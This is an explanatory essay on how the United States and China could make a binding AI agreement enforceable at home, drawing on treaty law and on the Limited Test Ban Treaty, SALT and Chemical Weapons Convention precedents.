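# Domestic Ratification of a Binding International AI Agreement

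## How a country becomes bound by an agreement, and who must approve it

An international agreement binds a country only after that country consents to it, and the leader who negotiates it often cannot give that consent alone. In the United States, the Constitution gives the Senate a vote on treaties. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. A binding AI agreement between the two countries would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

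In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When they met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The public learned of this from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Two presidents can reach such an understanding quickly, but whether it binds either country depends on the form they choose and on who approves it at home.

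### From negotiation to entry into force

A country becomes bound by an international agreement in several steps, which news reports often treat as one. Officials negotiate a text, and representatives of each government sign it. Each government then seeks whatever approval its own law requires. After that, it ratifies the agreement by declaring to the other states that its country consents to be bound. Two countries usually do this by exchanging documents. When there are more parties, each deposits its document with a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the official record. The agreement starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, on conditions set out in the text. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents, although newspapers often say that the Senate ratifies it. The president can still decline to ratify once the Senate has consented.

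The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the international rules. Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty without showing credentials. Under Articles 11 and 12, a signature alone is enough to bind a state if the negotiating states have agreed that it should be. Two presidents could therefore bind their countries under international law just by signing. But domestic law can require further approval, and a government that ignores this takes a risk abroad as well as at home, because under Article 27 a party cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform (subject to Article 46, on domestic rules about who may conclude treaties). Signing "subject to ratification" avoids this risk by leaving time for approval before the country is bound.

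Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's text can set how and when it enters into force. If the text doesn't specify this, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so one slow legislature can delay it for everyone. Article 25 allows the states to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally in the meantime, if they agree to.

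### What "treaty" means, and what a signature costs

Under Article 2 of the United Nations convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A protocol or an exchange of letters can qualify. American lawyers normally use the word for something narrower, an agreement to which the Senate has given its advice and consent by a two-thirds vote. They call this an Article II treaty, after the part of the Constitution that requires the vote. The convention leaves such domestic meanings alone. NAFTA, the North American trade agreement that took effect in 1994, was therefore a treaty in international law although it was never an Article II treaty. Even American usage wavers. In 1982 the Supreme Court read the word "treaty" in one statute to include agreements that had never gone to the Senate, as the Congressional Research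 Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) records. (The service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

Signing subject to ratification still has a legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply. If two governments signed a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train an AI model, Article 18 would not oblige either of them to enforce the cap before ratifying. One could argue that a very large training run completed in the interval would defeat the treaty's purpose, since the finished model would still exist when the cap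 began, or that the run was simply lawful conduct before the deadline. Either government could also end its own duty by announcing that it would not ratify.

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. Its courts and executive branch generally treat the convention as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation. But Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told a Senate hearing in 2016 that the Senate believes the convention departs from customary law "in important respects".

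### Four American routes

A president can make a commitment to another government in four forms, which differ in who votes on it and whether it is binding.

| Route | Who votes | Threshold | Binding in international law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The Senate | Two thirds of senators present and voting (67 if all 100 vote) | Yes, after the president ratifies and the treaty enters into force |
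| Congressional-executive agreement | The House and the Senate | A simple majority in each, but usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes, once in force |
| Sole executive agreement | Nobody in Congress | None | Yes, once in force |
| Political commitment | Nobody in Congress | None | No |

The Article II treaty is the only one of these that the Constitution describes, but it is now the exception. The figures here come from a 2026 draft by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of US law, as reproduced in The ALI Adviser. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the federal government concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements, which are binding agreements made without the Senate's treaty vote. From 1939 to 1989, by the State Department's count, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so about 94 percent of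 the later agreements were made outside Article II. Only 5.5 percent of the agreements in a study covering 1946 to 1972 rested solely on the president's own authority, while 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute and 6.2 percent on an earlier treaty.

Congress has authorised international agreements by statute since 1792, when it let the postmaster general arrange the exchange of mail with foreign postmasters. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains that Congress can act before negotiations, after them, or both. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, gives the executive advance permission to conclude data-sharing agreements with countries that meet a detailed list of requirements. The trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA went to Congress after it was signed. Some laws combine the two approaches in a "report-and-wait"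 scheme. The executive sends Congress a proposed text, which takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval within a set time. If Congress passed a law of that kind covering AI, an agreement could take effect without a further vote.

A bill approving the agreement needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so a minority can use the filibuster to keep the bill from reaching a final vote. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. If they were united and all senators voted, they would need four Republicans to get a bill through and eleven to approve a treaty. The 60-vote rule may not last. Democratic senators are split over changing it (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*), and Trump has pressed Republicans to abolish it for legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *The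 not-so-secret filibuster society*). A simple majority of senators can in effect override the Senate's rules, but not the two-thirds requirement for treaties, which is in the Constitution. Without the filibuster for bills, a treaty would need sixteen more votes than a bill, up from seven now.

One reason a president might choose a treaty over an ordinary law is that no court has held the two to be interchangeable. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question that judges could not decide. Laurence Tribe has argued that the Constitution makes the treaty vote the only way for Congress to approve significant agreements, while Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argue that practice since the Second World War has made the ordinary law a full alternative. In practice, presidents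 and Congress settle the matter between themselves, subject by subject, and they have long disagreed about whether limits on arms may bypass the treaty vote.

State Department officials use eight factors to choose between a treaty and another form of agreement. The Congressional Research Service reproduces the list, which includes the risks for the nation as a whole, the need for further legislation, past practice, the preference of Congress, and the need to conclude the agreement promptly. For a limit on AI training, the national risks would favour a treaty, while urgency would favour almost any other form. There is little past practice to follow unless such a limit counts as arms control, where agreements have mostly gone through the Senate.

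Because a sole executive agreement needs no vote, it reaches only as far as the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents have used such agreements to settle financial claims against foreign governments and, in 1973, to end American participation in the Vietnam War. Where the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority, as it does over the recognition of foreign governments, an agreement may stand even if Congress objects. Elsewhere, judges tend to consider what Congress has said, usually by applying a test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case. Under that test, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. It is hard to see which exclusive power would cover private companies' training of AI models.

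A political commitment creates no legal obligation but may carry moral and political weight. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made undertakings on borders, human rights and security, took this form. Presidents claim the authority to make such commitments without Congress, though a law in force since 2023 requires them to report some. The Senate objected in 1969 with a non-binding resolution that a promise to use American forces abroad should have the backing of a treaty or a law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on how it is drafted. Under the State Department's rules as they stood in mid-2023, officials presumed that an agreement was binding unless there was clear evidence that the parties intended otherwise, and they also looked at its form and how specific its terms were.

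### The Senate's treaty procedure

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the Senate's separate rules for treaties. A treaty submitted by the president goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation. The committee has no deadline, and if it does not act, the treaty does not return to the president. Unlike a bill, which dies when a Congress ends every two years, a treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. The chairman controls the committee's agenda and can usually stop a treaty by never scheduling it. Ratification can take decades. The Genocide Convention was adopted in 1948, and the United States ratified it in 1988.

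A treaty that the committee reports goes onto the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations ready for debate, and must stay there for a day. The majority leader then asks for unanimous consent to take the treaty up or moves that the Senate go into executive session to consider it. Opponents cannot filibuster that motion if the leader makes it during an ordinary legislative session. But a leader who opposes the treaty can leave it on the calendar indefinitely by not bringing it up.

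On the floor, senators first consider the text of the treaty and may amend it. Any change then needs the agreement of the other country. Britain gave it in 1795, after the Senate had insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty on trade with the West Indies. Today the Senate frequently skips this stage by unanimous consent and goes straight to the resolution of ratification, the document on which it will vote. Senators can attach several kinds of condition to it:

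- Reservations change what the United States is agreeing to, and need the other party's acceptance.
- Understandings record how the United States interprets a provision.
- Declarations state the Senate's position on a wider issue.
- Other conditions may require the president to do something, such as certify facts to the Senate before ratifying.

The president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting the conditions the Senate attaches to it. Each condition needs only a simple majority, which is easy to overlook because the treaty itself needs two-thirds. Fifty-one senators, too few to approve a treaty, can therefore attach a reservation that the president or the foreign government will refuse. The danger for supporters is that accepting such a reservation seems, at the time, necessary to win the last few votes.

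Senators can filibuster the treaty, the resolution and each condition. If the Senate votes to end debate, a step called cloture, it has at most 30 more hours for consideration and must finish with all amendments and reservations before the final vote. Consent requires two thirds of the senators present and voting, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty if all 100 vote, and 31 can if only 90 vote. If the Congress ends before the Senate has finished, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again, and the Senate must restart its floor proceedings.

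The formal steps in the Senate would fit within a week. They include two one-day waits, both of which the Senate can waive, and 30 hours after cloture. Delay comes from the committee and the calendar, which have no deadlines, and from the search for 67 votes. An opponent in the right post can therefore stall a treaty without winning a vote against it. Disposing of a treaty permanently is difficult, though, because a motion to postpone it indefinitely needs a two-thirds vote.

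### When a binding treaty still needs a law

Ratification binds the United States under international law, but it does not always give American officials or judges new powers. A self-executing provision has the force of federal law as soon as the treaty takes effect. Courts will not enforce a provision that is not self-executing until Congress passes implementing legislation.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had convicted José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, of murder and sentenced him to death. Nobody had told him of his right under a consular treaty to have Mexico's consulate informed of his arrest. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. In 2004 that court ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín,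 and that each was entitled to a review of the conviction and sentence. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment. Texas's highest criminal court refused because Medellín had raised the point too late under state rules.

The justices sided with Texas by six votes to three. They accepted that the judgment created an obligation for the United States under international law, and then asked whether any treaty made it enforceable in an American court. Under the United Nations Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a commitment to future action by the political branches. In support, he cited the Charter's remedy for non-compliance, an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States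 has a veto.

Bush's memorandum failed for a related reason, which is that Congress is responsible for turning a treaty of this kind into domestic law. The Senate had consented to the treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect of their own. Bush tried to give them that effect by memorandum, which went against the implied will of Congress, and presidential power is weakest in that situation under Justice Jackson's test. The president could still seek compliance by other constitutional means, but could not order a state to set aside its own law.

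Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money or create criminal penalties, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point. If the United States promised to license large AI training runs, pay inspectors and punish violators, it would very probably need a statute for at least part of the agreement. On the treaty route, supporters would need the votes of 67 senators for the treaty. They would also need a bill to pass both the House and the Senate, where it usually takes 60 votes to end debate.

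Congress might not pass the legislation needed to carry out a treaty. When the Jay Treaty required funding in 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives was bound to provide it. James Madison, then a member of the House, replied that a legislature with no choice in the matter would have no will of its own. No court has settled the dispute. If a president ratifies a treaty and Congress then declines to legislate, the United States can be in breach of the treaty while its officials lack the power under domestic law to comply. A congressional-executive agreement can avoid this problem because a single statute can both approve the agreement and grant the powers to carry it out, as one did in 2020 for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

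## The 1963 test ban and SALT: quick approval, approval by ordinary law, and no approval

The United States concluded its first major nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union between 1963 and 1979, and presidents sought approval for them in different ways. The Senate approved the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after it was signed. In 1972 both houses of Congress passed an ordinary law approving the SALT I Interim Agreement, a temporary limit on missiles, eighteen weeks after it was signed. The Senate never voted on SALT II, the 1979 treaty meant to replace the Interim Agreement, although both governments said for years that they would respect its limits.

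### Seven weeks for the test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests as long as the fallout stays inside the country that conducts them. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and finished a text of five short articles within ten days. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. According to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. Approval required 66 of the 99 votes cast, so supporters had 14 more than they needed.

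Those dates leave out five years of failed talks. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) follows the negotiations from a conference of experts in 1958 through a long deadlock and collapse in Geneva. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one for a complete ban and one that still allowed underground tests. The Moscow negotiators therefore began with a draft and a thorough knowledge of each other's objections. Senators knew the subject too. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) reminded them that Eisenhower had proposed this kind of treaty in 1959, that the Senate had passed a resolution on it the same year, and that both parties' 1960 platforms had included pledges on it.

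Inspection had been the main obstacle to a complete ban. Instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American officials wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a ban that did not cover underground tests in order to avoid this dispute, according to the Arms Control Association.

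This also removed an objection in Washington. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had rejected any complete ban that lacked adequate on-site verification and did not allow tests too small to detect. In July their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), written for the defense secretary, accepted that a ban permitting underground tests did not need on-site verification. American aircraft, ships and sensors could detect most tests in the other three environments from outside the Soviet Union. Kennedy could tell senators that the treaty covered only tests "that we ourselves can police".

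The treaty was easy to carry out at home as well. The federal government conducted every American nuclear test, so a president could comply by not ordering tests in the banned environments. Congress didn't have to regulate any company or give officials new powers.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

The Joint Chiefs' support was still in doubt when the treaty was signed. They had opposed an earlier American draft as contrary to the national interest, because the Soviet Union could have gone on testing secretly below the level that American instruments could detect. On 12 August they completed the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which set four conditions for any limited ban:

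- The Soviet Union must have no significant lead in an important area of nuclear weapons that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating must not seriously affect the military balance.
- Withdrawal must be quick and uncomplicated.
- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring enough advantages elsewhere to compensate.

The Joint Chiefs judged that the treaty did not meet the first condition, because the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. They supported ratification under the fourth condition, since they thought the treaty might slow the spread of nuclear weapons and widen the split between Moscow and Beijing. Their bigger worry was that the West would relax, so they made their support depend on four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground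 tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better detection of foreign tests.

The United States could carry out all four safeguards alone. If the Senate had written them into the treaty, Kennedy would have had to go back to Khrushchev. Instead he promised them in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, who had suggested that he write one. *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Besides the safeguards, Kennedy confirmed that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, a point Eisenhower had raised, and that it did not imply recognition of East Germany. He also promised to act if anyone used Cuba, where Soviet troops were stationed, to get round the treaty. The letter is dated 10 September,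 the day after NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported the opening of the floor debate.

The Joint Chiefs' backing mattered because other experts attacked the treaty in public and in closed hearings. Time magazine's report on the August hearings covers several of them. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, told a Senate subcommittee that the treaty was not in the national interest. The physicist Edward Teller said it would prevent the United States from perfecting a missile defence. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force and one of the Joint Chiefs, said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the negotiators had not already initialled it. Thomas Kuchel, a Republican senator, asked the chemist Willard Libby how a senator should decide when generals and scientists disagreed, and Libby said Kuchel would have to make up his own mind.

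Walter Poole, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history for 1961 to 1964, judges that their testimony was instrumental in removing the remaining doubts. He records that their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, later called the endorsement the greatest "diplomatic" triumph of his career. The safeguards they proposed on 12 August became the core of Kennedy's letter a month later, which supports Poole's judgment, although an official history might be expected to rate the Chiefs' influence highly.

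Kennedy also campaigned outside the Senate. Two days after the signing, he met the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, whose members went over their advertising plans with him, according to the Miller Center's *Meetings* (1963). Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, drafted letters for Kennedy to use to win public support. The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of the fallout, which had already given voters a reason to want atmospheric testing to end.

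Quick approval required a narrower treaty. Neither government had to stop developing nuclear weapons, and the first safeguard committed the United States to an active programme of underground tests. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers' arms development by making such tests routine. An AI agreement that restricted only activities each government could observe from outside, and let companies continue AI development by another method, might be approved just as quickly and face the same criticism.

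### 1972: one treaty and one law

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and soon stalled over which weapons to limit. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Americans insisted on at least starting to limit offensive weapons too. In May 1971 the two sides settled on a treaty on ABM systems and a partial, temporary limit on offensive weapons, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements on 26 May 1972.

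The ABM Treaty was permanent and detailed. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two defended areas, with up to 100 launchers in each. The United States had to abandon a site already under construction in Montana. The Interim Agreement was much more limited. It froze the number of land- and sea-based long-range missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement.

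That difference decided how each went to Congress. In a letter to Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for a joint resolution, which becomes law in the same way as a bill. The Department of State (1972) said this was because the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and time, pending a treaty. A 1961 statute required either a treaty or new legislation for agreements that limited American armaments, so Nixon could not have relied on his own authority without a legal fight.

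Rogers told Nixon that the two governments also had an understanding about the wait for approval. Until the agreements took effect, neither would do anything they prohibited, unless one gave notice that it did not intend to go ahead. Work in Montana could therefore stop before any senator had voted. This was a promise of restraint rather than a legal obligation to comply, but it meant that a delay in Congress would not leave time for a last rush of construction.

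The Senate approved the ABM Treaty quickly, ten weeks after it was signed. The Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously on 21 July, and the full Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*.

The Interim Agreement took longer, although it was the simpler document and nominally needed only a majority. The House passed the joint resolution by 330 votes to 7 on 18 August, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, wanted to add an amendment, and senators could not agree on a time limit for debating it. Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, was still telling journalists in September that the resolution was blocked. On 12 September, Mansfield filed a motion to end debate. The Senate carried it two days later by 76 to 15, according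 to a list of the period's *Cloture Motions*, and then passed the resolution by 88 to 2. Because senators had replaced the House's text with their own, the House had to vote again. It accepted the new version by 308 to 4 on 25 September, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*, and Nixon signed it on 30 September.

The statute needed three votes on passage and one to end debate, while the treaty had needed a single Senate vote. Determined opponents could also hold the statute to the same threshold as a treaty, because under the 1972 rules ending debate took two thirds of the senators voting. The Senate lowered that threshold to 60 votes in 1975, so SALT I did not have the seven-vote advantage that a statute has over a treaty today.

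### What Jackson's amendment demanded

Jackson disliked the Interim Agreement because it let the Soviet Union keep its lead in land-based long-range missiles, of which it had about three for every two American ones. The administration replied that the United States was ahead in bombers, overseas bases and missiles that could carry several warheads. Jackson did not think better technology could make up for smaller numbers in a permanent treaty.

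Jackson's amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". It did not change the Interim Agreement itself. Jackson said in the debate that he wanted equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

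The amendment was a request that a president could legally have ignored. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that it still served Jackson well. Few senators wanted to vote against equality, and once the Senate had adopted the standard, Jackson could decide whether the next treaty met it. The administration also accepted numerical equality, according to an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), after Jackson dropped another proposal that threatened to end the agreement if the Soviet Union carried out a large weapons build-up.

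The chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1972 was troubled by the same imbalance. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's film *The United States and SALT* (1979), he said that he had supported SALT I because Nixon made a firm commitment to modernise American strategic forces. In both 1963 and 1972, the military supported a limit after the president had promised to keep building whatever the limit still allowed.

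### The law that permits either route

The 1961 statute behind Nixon's choice was the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. Its provision on arms limits is still in force, with changes, as section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It forbids any action under that law "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power in Article II of the Constitution or is "authorized by the enactment of further affirmative legislation by the Congress".

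Under the second exception, Congress accepts a congressional-executive agreement as a lawful means of arms control. The word "further" means that officials cannot rely on an older, general statute for the authority. A new law could presumably give it before negotiators had settled a text, since the provision does not require Congress to vote after the signing.

The provision originally covered any obligation to disarm or to limit forces or armaments. Congress added the test of military significance in 1994. Officials can now argue that a minor limit falls outside the provision, although the text does not define "militarily significant" or specify who decides what qualifies.

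The wording leaves other gaps. It restricts action taken under a statute, so a president might claim that an agreement resting only on the president's constitutional powers is exempt. Courts would probably be sceptical, because the president would be acting against the plain wishes of Congress. A political commitment seems to fall outside the provision because it is non-binding. The provision also covers only US forces and armaments, so whether it would apply to a cap on AI training depends on whether an AI model counts as an armament.

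### Can a statute replace the Senate's vote?

Congress can say which forms of agreement it will accept, but if the Constitution requires a treaty for important agreements, section 2573(b) cannot make a joint resolution sufficient. Scholars argued over whether the Constitution requires this in the 1990s, after Congress approved NAFTA by ordinary law.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended the practice in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995). They point out that Article II lets the president make treaties with the Senate's consent but doesn't say this is the only way to make international agreements. Congress has its own powers over foreign commerce and the armed forces, and it can pass any law "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers. Much of their case is historical. After the Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and 1920, many Americans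 came to see the two-thirds rule as a danger to peace. In 1945 the House passed a constitutional amendment that would have let majorities of both chambers approve treaties. The Senate never adopted it, but it joined the House in approving major agreements by statute, beginning with American membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Ackerman and Golove argue that this settlement changed the Constitution in practice as fully as an amendment would have.

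Laurence Tribe replied in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995) that the Constitution sets out how to amend it, and that a political understanding between the two chambers does not qualify. He reads the treaty clause as the exclusive procedure for agreements important enough to be treaties. The framers gave each state an equal voice in the Senate and required two thirds so that a bare majority could not bind the country. That protection disappears if a president can choose the easier procedure whenever the votes are lacking. The Constitution mentions "agreements" as well as treaties, so some must fall outside the clause, and the weak point in Tribe's argument is explaining which ones do. Ackerman and Golove avoid that problem but have a harder time explaining why the framers wrote a demanding rule that presidents could ignore.

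John Yoo took a position between them in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001). He accepts statutes for subjects that the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as trade, and thinks they may even be necessary, because a treaty made without the House would bypass its legislative power. He would require treaties for matters outside those powers and for matters where the president and Congress have competing authority, and he includes arms control among the subjects that need a treaty. His test would split an AI agreement, since a rule for companies that train and sell models looks like regulation of commerce, which Congress can enact by statute, while a limit on models built for the armed forces looks more like arms control.

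Oona Hathaway supports the statutory route when Congress votes after negotiations. *Treaties' End* (2008) argues that such laws, passed by both chambers, could replace most Article II treaties. Her main objection is to authority that Congress grants in advance. *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009) estimates that agreements made under such authority account for about 80 percent of the country's international legal commitments, and Congress usually plays no further part in them. Congress has difficulty taking this authority back because the president can veto the repeal. Hathaway also doubts that a free hand makes a president a stronger negotiator. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, she notes that negotiators who must satisfy Congress can refuse concessions more credibly. To reduce delay, she proposes a wider "fast track", in which Congress votes on a finished agreement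 under a streamlined procedure.

This distinction matters for any agreement that has to take effect quickly. Advance authority is the fastest binding route that section 2573(b) appears to allow, but it is also the one that Hathaway, who supports approval by statute, objects to most. A fast-track vote would take longer but give both chambers a say on the actual terms.

Government lawyers have supported approval by statute. The Justice Department advised in 1996 that Congress can authorise the president to substantially change American obligations under an existing treaty, including an arms control treaty. Presumably Congress could also approve a new arms agreement by statute. But executive branch lawyers have an interest in keeping the president's options open, and their opinion does not bind senators. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) notes that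 in 2010 the Senate insisted on the treaty route for further arms reductions.

SALT I is the best precedent for approving an arms limit by statute, but a narrow one. The agreement was temporary, it accompanied a treaty, and the administration presented it as a step towards another treaty. A president who sent Congress a permanent limit on AI as an ordinary bill could cite the 1972 approval as proof that the method is lawful. Opponents could answer that Congress has accepted this method only for a stopgap.

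### SALT II: signed, debated and never approved

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the first instalment of the permanent agreement, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It was to run until the end of 1985. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling later to 2,250, with lower ceilings for missiles that carried several warheads. The totals were equal, as Jackson had demanded, but the Soviet Union could keep 308 launchers for very large missiles that had no American counterpart. Jackson, who had also wanted the limits to take account of throw-weight, opposed the treaty.

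The Senate Foreign Relations Committee began hearings in July. Its published volume of them, *SALT II Treaty* (1979), includes a statement by Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, and a letter from the director of the CIA on whether the United States could verify compliance. Kissinger wanted the Senate to tie its consent to higher military spending. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, a summary of the arguments by a conservative research institute, traced the dispute to opposite assumptions. Supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so small differences in their parts did not matter, while opponents thought the United States was falling behind, so each difference did. Testimony about particular missiles was unlikely to settle this disagreement about the overall balance.

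The committee's chairman, Frank Church, then interrupted the hearings. On 30 August 1979 Church, a Democrat who supported the treaty and faced a difficult re-election campaign in Idaho, announced that a Soviet combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers was in Cuba. He said that the Senate would not approve SALT II while the brigade remained. The treaty did not concern Cuba, and officials later concluded that a Soviet unit had been there since about 1962. Kennedy had dealt with the same presence in 1963 in one paragraph of a letter. Carter told the country on 1 October that the brigade was no reason to abandon the treaty, and the Soviet troops stayed. By then the dispute had taken up weeks in which the Senate might have begun its debate.

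The president had hoped to repeat the quick approval of 1963, but the committee recommended the treaty on 9 November by only nine votes to six. In December the Armed Services Committee, which specialised in defence but had no formal vote on the treaty, adopted a report saying that the treaty as it stood was not in the national interest. Ten members supported the report and seven abstained.

Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the floor debate. He did not withdraw the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. The committee votes suggest that Carter was already short of 67 senators before the invasion. FAS's *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* (2015) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted three arms control treaties that the Senate never voted on and would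 probably have rejected. The delays made matters worse, because each additional month increased the chance that an unrelated event would decide the result.

Carter said that the United States would observe the SALT II limits without Senate approval, as long as the Soviet Union observed them too. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, continued this policy after taking office in 1981, though each government accused the other of violations. Once Reagan had made clear that he would not seek ratification, the United States no longer had the limited legal duty that comes with signing a treaty. The wording of section 2573(b) does not appear to cover observing the limits purely as a policy, because the policy created no obligation.

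For several years this arrangement gave both countries much of what ratification would have given them. They could already watch each other's launchers by satellite, and exceeding the ceilings would have cost money. But the arrangement was easy to end, because the treaty had never entered into force and Reagan did not have to give formal notice of withdrawal. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions about nuclear forces on the SALT limits, and in November the United States exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber equipped with cruise missiles.

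## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–1998: inspecting private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in Paris on 13 January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, which limited what two governments did with their own weapons, it also applies to private industry. Because many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons, companies must report what they make and international inspectors may visit their plants. Many proposals for AI would work in much the same way. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, more than four years after the signing and five days before it entered into force. Congress took almost eighteen more months to pass the law needed to carry it out.

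### What companies had to accept

Members of the convention declare their relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors on routine visits. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it (Tucker 2001, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*).

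The burden on a company depends on what it makes. Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, gave these estimates at a hearing on business, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997):

| Chemicals | Commercial use | Americans affected |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their direct ingredients | Little or none | 11 facilities |
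| Schedule 2: other direct ingredients | Limited | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients | Wide | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals, made in bulk | Wide | Up to 1,800 companies |

Companies in the last group only had to file a short annual report, and inspectors could not make routine visits to them for the first three years.

### The vote that the Senate cancelled

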